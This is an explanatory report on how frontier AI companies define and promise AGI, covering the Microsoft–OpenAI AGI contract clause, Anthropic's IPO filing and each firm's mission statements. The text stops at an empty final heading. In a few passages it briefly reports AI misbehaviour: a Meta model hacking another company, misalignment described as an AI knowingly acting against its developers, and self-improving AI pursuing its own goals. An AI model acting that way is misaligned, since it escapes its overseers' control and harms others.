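# AI companies' stated goal of building AGI and the claim that most knowledge work can be automated

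## The companies, the basic terms and the kinds of public statement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would match or exceed people across most cognitive or economically valuable tasks; the exact definition varies by company. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI say they aim to create AGI. Some of their leaders have also said that AI will be able to do most knowledge work, which is roughly the paid work people do with information at a computer, and a few have given a date. These statements appear in charters, interviews, investor pitches and stock-market filings. How seriously to take each one depends partly on who made it and where, because the penalties for being wrong differ greatly.

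### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Eight companies, six American and two Chinese, make most of the relevant statements.

OpenAI was founded in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this technology to the general public. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The Axios article *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) put Anthropic ahead of its American rivals, largely because it had focused early on business customers. Anthropic went public in November 2026.

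Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also trains its own models, and in 2025 it named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Microsoft sells AI assistants called Copilot, invested early and heavily in OpenAI, and has begun to train its own models. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023, and his rocket company, SpaceX, now owns it.

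In China, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou and drew worldwide attention in early 2025 with a cheap, capable model. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Both companies have released many of their models for anyone to download and run.

These competitors also buy from, sell to and invest in one another. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) examines the document that Anthropic had to publish before selling shares. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing and compete with it. Its payments to SpaceX for computing could reach $3.1 billion a month, although either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. So when the head of one AI company predicts that machines will soon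 do most office work, the prediction helps support the value of several others. Agreement among executives is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their companies had no financial ties.

### Models and agents

In this field, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. The most common kind, the large language model, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model tries to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to slightly improve the predictions. Later rounds of training reward the model for following instructions and for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. In its briefing *AGI*, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, attributes recent progress to scaling (more computing power,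 data and parameters) and to better algorithms. It notes that people in the field disagree about whether a few more years of scaling would produce AGI or whether a fundamentally new approach is needed.

A model by itself turns an input into an output and stops. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. For example, if a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, the model requests a file, and the surrounding program opens it and passes back the contents. The model then writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, until the tests pass or it stops without a fix. Claims about automating jobs are mostly claims about agents, since very few jobs consist of answering one question at a time. An agent may also base many further steps on a mistake before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's user sees each answer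 and may notice the error.

By December 2026, agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Attackers have used AI to find weaknesses in software and write malicious programs. AI could also draft legal documents, review code and analyse records, though its reliability varied, and people still chose the goals and checked much of the output. These abilities fall well short of AGI as METR defines it, which would automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months.

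### Knowledge work

Knowledge work is paid work whose main input and output are information, and most of it is done at a computer. The boundary is loose. METR's list of fields that AGI could automate includes software, law, finance, clinical diagnosis, product design and the creative arts, though clinicians do much of their work away from a computer.

It helps to look at jobs as bundles of tasks. O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, lists the tasks in hundreds of occupations. O*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists 14 tasks for people who assist lawyers. O*NET OnLine also has comparable lists for software developers and, in *How do they match*, for accountants. The table gives a selection of these tasks. O*NET does not sort tasks into the table's two columns, and some could go in either.

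| Job | Tasks done mostly with documents, data or code | Tasks that depend on other people or on being somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | Draft and review contracts, briefs and wills; search statutes and public records; summarise case records | Meet clients; call upon witnesses to testify; appraise and inventory property for estates |
| Software developer | Correct errors in existing software; design new systems; report on a project's status | Consult customers and other departments about design and maintenance |
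| Accountant or auditor | Compute taxes and prepare returns; analyse budgets; examine accounting records | Report to management on audit results and recommend changes |

The paralegal is the most instructive of the three because the job sounds like pure paperwork. Every paralegal in O*NET's survey used email daily, but 75% also had face-to-face discussions and 73% spoke on the telephone every day. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, some carry exhibits to the courtroom and set up the equipment. An AI that drafted every document perfectly would still leave part of the job undone, though a law firm might need fewer paralegals. The Bureau expects AI to hold down demand for the occupation, which had about 376,200 jobs in 2024.

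There is no standard official count of knowledge workers, so occupational data has to be used as a substitute. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in October 2026, 44.9% of the 164 million people at work in the United States had management, professional or related occupations, and another 9.9% worked in office and administrative support. Together, these groups made up 54.8% of people at work, or about 90 million people. The combined share was 63.9% among women and 46.6% among men.

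This is surely too wide, since the management and professional group includes nurses and schoolteachers. DPE AFL-CIO's *The Professional and Technical Workforce*, a fact sheet from a coalition of American unions, lists 10.1 million health practitioners and technicians and 9.4 million people in education, training and libraries in 2023. Excluding all of them lowers the share to roughly 43%. That is probably too strict, because doctors and lecturers also handle a lot of information, and neither figure includes sales staff, some of whom spend the whole day on a screen and a phone. Somewhere between two-fifths and a little over half of American workers seems a fair estimate, but it is a rough one and doesn't cover other countries.

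### Five kinds of statement

A company can talk about AGI in a founding mission, a research goal with a target date, a leader's prediction, a claim to customers or investors, or a disclosure it is legally liable for. News reports often don't distinguish between these.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and says that the timeline remains uncertain. A mission can hardly turn out to be false, but the Charter also contains at least one promise specific enough for OpenAI to break. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it, typically once the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The main risk of breaking this promise is to OpenAI's reputation, although Elon Musk, one of its founders, has also taken the company to court over its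 early commitments.

Some companies' missions have more legal backing than others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains its prospectus, describes the firm as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its certificate of incorporation therefore names a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company must balance this purpose against the financial interests of its stockholders and the interests of the people its conduct affects. That duty leaves room for interpretation, and only stockholders can sue to enforce it.

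Outsiders can at least check a dated research goal against its deadline. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company was aiming for an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He also said that it might totally fail. A company that misses such a date loses some credibility with recruits, partners and its own staff, but little else. People could also disagree about whether a given system counts as an "intern".

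Leaders' predictions differ from goals because they describe what will happen, whoever brings it about. When Musk introduced xAI in 2023, he predicted full AGI by 2029. If 2029 passes without it, he will have been wrong in public, but that rarely does executives much harm, and without an agreed definition of AGI he may not even have to admit the error. Predictions in the form of probabilities are even harder to prove wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, an estimate that humanity's survival would not disprove. Only a long record of such forecasts from the same person would show whether the numbers are reliable.

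Companies have a financial stake in what they tell customers and investors. In one much-discussed case, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its addressable market (the total yearly spending that a company says its products could compete for) exceeded $30 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*, explains how the estimate gets so large. A software company would normally start from what businesses spend on software, which an analyst quoted by Fried puts at almost $1.5 trillion a year outside China. Anthropic reportedly started from the value of all the work that AI models could complete, so its estimate already assumes that AI can do most knowledge work.

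That makes the $30 trillion poor evidence for the claim. It is close to the annual output of the United States. Anthropic reportedly aims for sales of close to $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, less than 1% of that figure. SpaceX had recently estimated its own market at a similar $28.5 trillion. Alex Brunicki, an investor at the venture firm Backed VC, told Nolan that professionals would treat Anthropic's number as a kind of mission statement and build their own forecasts from contracts and products, while small investors were more likely to take it at face value. A company that oversells risks a fall in its share price and, if it has misled investors about something material, a lawsuit. But a market size is a theoretical maximum, so it is hard to prove that an estimate was too high.

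Legal disclosures are the most expensive to get wrong. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement misstated or omitted a material fact, without having to show that the company meant to deceive them. The law that shields many corporate forecasts from such suits does not cover initial public offerings. The rules affect a company's wording well before the sale. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a draft filing, it gave no price or number of shares and stated that it was not offering any securities.

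The public version followed on 26 October. By Nolan's count, about 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks, including that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies mostly have an incentive to include such warnings, so they are weaker evidence than an admission against interest would be. A company may be held liable for omitting a danger but loses almost nothing by listing one that never occurs, so lawyers include whatever is plausible. A risk factor shows that the company thought a harm worth mentioning, but not how likely the harm is.

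Readers disagreed about how candid the filing was. Nolan thought its risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest that any company going public had made. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played the danger down "quite a lot", since it mentioned existential risk briefly and Anthropic generally wanted to sound like a normal company. He also found in it a business strategy of using AI to build better AI, and a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. One filing can therefore contain a mission, a goal and a disclosure, so each sentence needs its own label.

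Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. That is a fair description, because the form is meant to tell buyers how they might lose money. The filing includes harm to the public where that harm could also cost the company money. For instance, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

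## How the companies define AGI

The companies that say they are building AGI don't agree on what it is. Their definitions differ in which people they compare the AI with, which tasks they include, how many of those tasks it has to do and how well, and whether it must work without supervision. Most are a single sentence, so their meaning depends heavily on how words like "most" and "humans" are interpreted.

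### The main definitions

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must do better than people, not just match them, and work largely on its own. OpenAI doesn't specify whether physical work counts, or which humans it means. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that company definitions could refer to the best person at each task, a random person or an average of all humanity. The choice of comparison makes a large difference. Most adults can't prepare a company's tax return, so an AI could beat the average adult at it and still be worse than any accountant.

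OpenAI sometimes describes AGI more loosely. In an April court filing against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) described it as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning work or what share of it. Read literally, that would include a chess program. But the phrase comes from the opening summary of a legal argument, so it is probably shorthand rather than a new definition.

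Google DeepMind defines AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", a definition Fletcher and Khan present alongside OpenAI's. Unlike OpenAI's, it requires AI only to match humans, excludes physical labour, includes unpaid cognitive tasks, and doesn't require autonomy.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are people with the skill being tested, so a translation system is compared with translators. To count as general at a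 given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

Morris and colleagues thought that their "competent" level of AGI came closest to what earlier writers had meant by AGI. They put the ChatGPT of 2023 one level lower, at "emerging". They treated autonomy as a separate scale, since people can choose to use a very capable system as a tool. They did not provide a list of tasks, and Fletcher and Khan regard the choice of tasks as the central problem that the scheme leaves unsolved.

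Microsoft's wording is the most demanding, though it is not quite the company's own definition. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in 2025 that people often see AGI as the point where AI can "match human performance at all tasks", a test no human being could pass. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has suggested an economic standard instead, growth of 10% a year in world output, which METR lists among its examples. This standard measures AI's effect on the economy, so a highly capable system that regulators kept off the market would not meet it.

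Anthropic mostly avoids the term AGI. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), Dario Amodei called it an imprecise term with a lot of science-fiction baggage and wrote about "powerful AI" instead. He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems, write very good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It could use every tool available to a remote worker, including a keyboard, video and the internet. It would work on its own on tasks that take days or weeks, asking questions when necessary, as a smart employee would. It would have no body but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies could run at once, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His description is much more detailed than the one-sentence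 definitions, but it can't be used as a test because he doesn't explain how to classify a system that has only some of these properties.

For comparison, a definition from outside the companies comes from the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. As METR quotes him, he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He was concerned about how such machines would affect the balance of power.

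The other is psychometric, meaning it borrows from how psychologists measure human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reading and writing, reasoning, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories, and gives each a weight of 10%. The paper scores GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at about 57%. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The scores make progress easy to follow, but the equal weights are a convention, and a person who couldn't store long-term memories would lose far more than a tenth of their usefulness to an employer.

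| Definition | Compared with | Range of tasks | Threshold | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | "Humans" | Economically valuable work | Outperform, at most of it | High |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Humans" | Cognitive tasks | Match, at most of them | Not mentioned |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" (2023) | Skilled adults | Wide range of non-physical tasks | At least the median, at most of them | Graded separately |
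| Microsoft's description of common usage (2025) | Humans in general | All tasks | Match, at every one | Not mentioned |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" (2024) | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields, through a computer | Exceed | Works alone for days or weeks |
| Gubrud (1997) | The human brain | Industrial and military operations | Rival or surpass, usable in essentially all | Not mentioned |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Match, in all ten | Not mentioned |

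### A hard case

Suppose a system can prove theorems that mathematicians have been unable to prove for a century, but fails at many ordinary office jobs. For example, it loses track of instructions over a week and doesn't notice when a colleague has changed a file.

A system that proves theorems but fails at office work is probably not AGI under OpenAI's Charter, since hardly anyone earns a living by proving theorems and many people work in offices. It also falls short of Gubrud's definition and of Microsoft's, under which a single failure rules a system out. It partly fits Amodei's description of powerful AI. It does one of the things he lists, but it can't be left alone with a long task.

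The system might or might not meet Google DeepMind's one-sentence definition, depending on what counts as a task. It may pass most tasks the size of "reconcile these two accounts" but fail most tasks the size of keeping a firm's books for a quarter. Hendrycks and colleagues would give the system little credit for proving theorems, because their mathematics score stops at what a well-educated adult can do and contributes at most 10 points out of 100. Its failures at office work would mainly lower its memory score.

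*Levels of AGI* handles this case best. Morris and colleagues could rate the system superhuman at the narrow task of proving theorems but only emerging or competent in general, and both ratings would be informative. This approach is less useful to someone who wants a yes or no, but either answer would mislead people about such an uneven system.

### What counts as "most work"

Even with a fixed list of tasks, the conclusion depends on how one adds them up. This example uses invented numbers for a small economy whose people work a total of 2,000 hours a week.

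| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Hours a week | Pay per hour | Total pay | Does AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, analysis and coding | 60 | 400 | $60 | $24,000 | Yes |
| Customer service and scheduling | 25 | 500 | $24 | $12,000 | No |
| Managing and negotiating | 15 | 100 | $100 | $10,000 | No |
| Physical work | 10 | 1,000 | $25 | $25,000 | No |

AI is better than people at everything in the first row and at nothing else. Its share of the work comes out as follows.

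| | By number of tasks | By hours | By pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without physical work | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| With physical work | 55% | 20% | 34% |

If "most" means more than half, this AI does most work by number of tasks but not by hours, whether or not physical work counts. By pay, it does most work only if physical work is excluded. Counting tasks is the least trustworthy method because the result depends on how finely someone has divided the list. Splitting the same physical work into 40 tasks instead of 10 would lower the AI's share of tasks from 55% to 43%, even with no change in the AI or the economy.

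"Economically valuable" suggests weighting jobs by pay, but the Charter gives no method for doing so. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed one, which he calls the Economic Turing Test. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would call it "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI.

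This is an improvement because someone could in principle run the test. It is also harder to pass than the example above because it counts whole jobs. If every worker in the imaginary economy spent part of the week on the phone to customers, AI might be better at 52% of office work by pay without passing the test for any whole job. Pay is also a flawed measure because people's earnings from a task fall once AI does it cheaply, so AI's share of the total could shrink even as it took over more work. Any test based on pay needs to use wages from a fixed year, preferably before the automation began.

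### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. VentureBeat later reported that the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover that system. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* report, people familiar with the matter said the clause was meant to keep such a powerful technology out of commercial use.

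Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information. The contract apparently borrowed the Charter's language. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page agreement, which became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, uses the same wording about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

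Once OpenAI's products began to make serious money, OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more concrete definition of AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that an undisclosed 2023 agreement added a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

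The $100 billion figure comes from OpenAI's structure, which capped investors' returns. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found in court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that a cap "larger than 90% of public companies" would constrain anyone much. Microsoft's target return was $92 billion, according to a January 2023 memo to its board that California Insider describes. That target may account for most of the $100 billion, and it was due to grow by 20% a year from 2025. If the AGI test followed it, the threshold would have doubled in about four years for reasons unrelated to AI.

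Profit is a strange measure of general intelligence. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, largely from advertising on a search engine that, as Fletcher and Khan observe, nobody has ever described as AGI. The phrase "ability to generate" also brings back much of the vagueness that the profit figure was meant to remove. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. A test based on profits earned would therefore have put AGI many years away, but a test based on ability could be met much sooner with a profit forecast.

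Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely, according to Fortune (2025). In Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a columnist thought it almost inevitable that such an opaque agreement, with so much money at stake, would end in a contractual dispute. The companies renegotiated instead. On 28 October OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the outcome:

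- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud provider for OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, so the clause had largely lost its original purpose by then. It still affected money and exclusivity, and OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. An expert panel makes sense when two parties have opposing interests, but the experts need criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* pointed out that the companies had published no definition,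 no criteria and no names for the panel. In a joint statement four months later, Microsoft and OpenAI said the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", but still did not disclose it.

On 27 April the companies amended the deal again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the wording about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Verge drew the same conclusion. The commentator M.G. Siegler thought Microsoft had got rid of the clause in exchange for letting OpenAI sell its models through Amazon's cloud.

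They are very likely right about exclusivity and payments. But OpenAI did not mention Microsoft's rights to its research methods, so part of the clause may remain in the unpublished contract.

If a contract depends on an event, both sides, and if necessary a judge, must be able to tell when it has happened. Microsoft and OpenAI tried basing their terms on a sentence from a mission statement, then a sum of money, then a panel, and finally fixed dates. Only the dates were clear, and they work because they don't depend on AGI. The 2019 clause was easy to agree to when nobody expected it to matter, but it became unworkable once AGI seemed close enough to argue about. Other promises that depend on AGI have the same weakness, including OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first.

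### Is the vagueness useful to the companies?

Fletcher and Khan call the companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments" that direct attention to certain abilities, legitimise existing business models and affect what proof regulators and investors can demand. They add that a contractual threshold for AGI may reward companies for delaying and for changing their definitions, because their incentives change at the threshold even if the technology does not.

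The chief executives' behaviour gives this some support. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before OpenAI signed a contract that depended on it. Nadella had dismissed companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a target of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 but said they would define what that meant when the time came, which makes the target hard to miss because OpenAI can fit the definition to the result.

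In a March 2025 post quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI said it used to think of AGI as a sudden moment but now saw it as one step in a long series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, if capability grows continuously, any threshold for AGI is arbitrary and arguing about where to set it is a waste of time. Morris and colleagues, who unlike OpenAI had no contract at stake, had also preferred several levels to a single threshold.

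The description of AI progress as gradual is largely right, but it is a poor excuse for leaving AGI undefined in promises and contracts. Children also grow up gradually, and the law still sets an age of adulthood because voting and signing contracts require a cutoff. A company that considers AGI a meaningless milestone can stop announcing it as a goal, or it can state what level of performance it means and on which tasks.

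The vagueness is probably not entirely a deliberate strategy, though. OpenAI wrote its definition in 2018, when it was a nonprofit with almost nothing to sell, and Musk has since used the vagueness against it. According to Fletcher and Khan, he argued in his lawsuit that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. Under the 2019 terms, that would have put them outside Microsoft's licence. Most likely, the vagueness began innocently and the companies have since had few reasons to fix it.

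A shared definition of AGI would resolve only some of the disagreement about it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement to differing definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, most of which language models drafted under human direction. But they also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

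## What each company says it is trying to build

Since 2018, most of the American AI companies have come to write less about machines that outperform people and more about tools that serve people, even though the systems they sell need less and less human help.

### OpenAI

In its Charter, OpenAI said it would try to build AGI directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so. Although it was worried about AGI, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

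Five years later, OpenAI's description of AGI no longer mentioned paid work. In the essay "Planning for AGI and beyond" (February 2023), OpenAI described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" that could give everyone help with almost any cognitive task. It also promised to operate as if the risks were existential. It cited three safeguards as evidence that its incentives were sound: the Charter's promise to help a rival instead of racing it, a cap on shareholders' returns, and a nonprofit that could override commercial interests. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

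OpenAI next extended its stated goal from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every cognitive field. In *Reflections* (January 2025), Altman wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI" in the traditional sense and was beginning to aim beyond it. A month earlier, as Time reported, he had guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less".

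In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) described OpenAI's goal as putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. He used the term AGI twice, compared with 12 times in OpenAI's Charter. Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, concluded that OpenAI now cared less about AGI and more about a broad rollout of its technology. More importantly, Altman left out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival. He wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. He did not withdraw the old promise or explain why it was missing, although he committed in the same document to being transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change.

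Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed three current goals in *Built for broad benefit* (called "Built to benefit everyone" in some press reports): an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. In their account, people would set the direction, make the trade-offs and decide what was worth doing.

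Taken literally, this doesn't contradict the Charter, because the Charter defines AGI by what it could do, while the 2026 sentence is about how much people should hand over to it. A hospital could own a machine that outperforms its doctors and still let them make the decisions. "Most" is also less than "everything", so AI could do 95% of paid work without contradicting either statement.

That is also why the sentence offers so little reassurance. OpenAI's customers will largely decide how far automation goes, and an employer who can buy a better and cheaper substitute for a worker doesn't have to consider which future Altman prefers. OpenAI earns money either way. In March, according to Fortune (2026), Altman said the company wanted to "flood the world with intelligence" and have people "just use it for everything". Deciding what is worth doing is also a role that most people aren't paid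 to fill, since employers mostly pay them to carry out what someone else has already decided.

The two documents come closest to conflict over autonomy. The Charter's AGI is "highly autonomous", whereas Altman and Pachocki want AI that stays under human control and tied to people's goals. They compare AI to the electricity that reached rural America in the 1920s. But people controlled the pumps and refrigerators that electricity powered, and electricity did not outperform farmers at running farms. OpenAI could make the aim of human control more concrete by naming tasks or decisions that it will not sell AI to take over, but it names none in the June note.

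Outside readers offered two explanations for the new tone, and both could be right. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* noted that OpenAI had retreated from its October 2025 goal of a fully autonomous researcher and now expected AI to work "in tandem" with its staff, for reasons that might be technical or social. TechRadar, which used the same sentence as its headline, suspected public relations ahead of OpenAI's own share offering.

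### Anthropic

Anthropic has never declared AGI its goal, so its wording has changed less. Its website describes its mission as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier" (Anthropic, 2026). Its October prospectus gives its public benefit purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI, but doesn't specify how capable that AI should be or when Anthropic should stop. That purpose would fit a company that never went beyond today's models or one that automated all office work.

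Amodei's essays are much more specific. "Machines of Loving Grace" is about the benefits, and in it he thought powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) is about the dangers. He described powerful AI as a test of humanity's maturity and discussed five kinds of risk: AI systems turning against people, individuals using AI for mass destruction, governments or companies using it to seize power, economic upheaval, and indirect effects that are hard to foresee. His aim was the same in both essays. In the second he argued that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable, because other companies would build it almost as fast and authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped.

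Because the legal purpose is broad, it matters who interprets it. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect a majority of the board. A special share gives the seven co-founders control of 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, which he considered a body for good governance more than for AI safety. He also read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

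### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The company now says it aims to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, still uses the term AGI and presents it mainly as a tool for science. His favourite example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes and earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In interviews in 2025, he spoke of "radical abundance" and said AI might help end disease within about a decade.

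Google DeepMind's most detailed account of what it expects to build is a safety paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (April 2025). The paper plans for AI at the "virtuoso" level of the scale devised by Morris and colleagues, which means performing at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The company's blog post about the paper, published the same week, used the much lower standard of matching humans at most cognitive tasks to describe AGI.

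Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that such systems would exist by 2030 and saw no reason for progress to stop at human level. They divided the dangers into misuse by people, misalignment (an AI knowingly acting against its developers' wishes), honest mistakes, and harms from interactions among many actors, none of whom is at fault. Their proposals deal with misuse and misalignment. The paper is about how to build AGI safely and doesn't discuss whether anyone should build it.

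### Meta

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company wanted to build general intelligence and release it as open source, so that anyone could download and adapt it. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he instead promised everyone a superintelligence that would help them reach their own goals, and he weakened the commitment to open source, saying Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source". He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work", leaving humanity to live on a dole. No large AI company states its aim in those terms, although the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter comes fairly close.

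He went further in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), where he wrote that "invention, not automation" would be superintelligence's greatest contribution and that employment would rise over time. He also said he couldn't understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. That is a fair question for Meta's rivals, but it also applies to his own forecast that small numbers of people with AI agents would run companies "at significant scale", since those companies would be using AI for work that employees do now. A model that can design a new product can usually also process invoices, and customers decide which task to use it for.

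Zuckerberg argued that broad access to AI is safer because it keeps power in balance. He said courts would become less fair if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer if everyone had one. The example works because the strengths of the two sides in a lawsuit can cancel out. A person who designs a dangerous pathogen has no such opponent, and the defenders need vaccines and factories as well as intelligence. Zuckerberg accepted that there was little precedent for judging this risk and proposed controlling physical materials instead. He also wanted to auction extra computing power to people who need it, which would favour whoever can pay most, even if the basic service is free.

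Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. A critic in Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* found the essay full of inconsistencies between inspiring words and what Zuckerberg and other technology leaders do. The essay also makes a large exception to its rule that people should direct AI. Zuckerberg thought every leading company, including Meta, would have to give some computing power to AI that improves itself, which he described as AI advancing its own goals.

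### Microsoft and xAI

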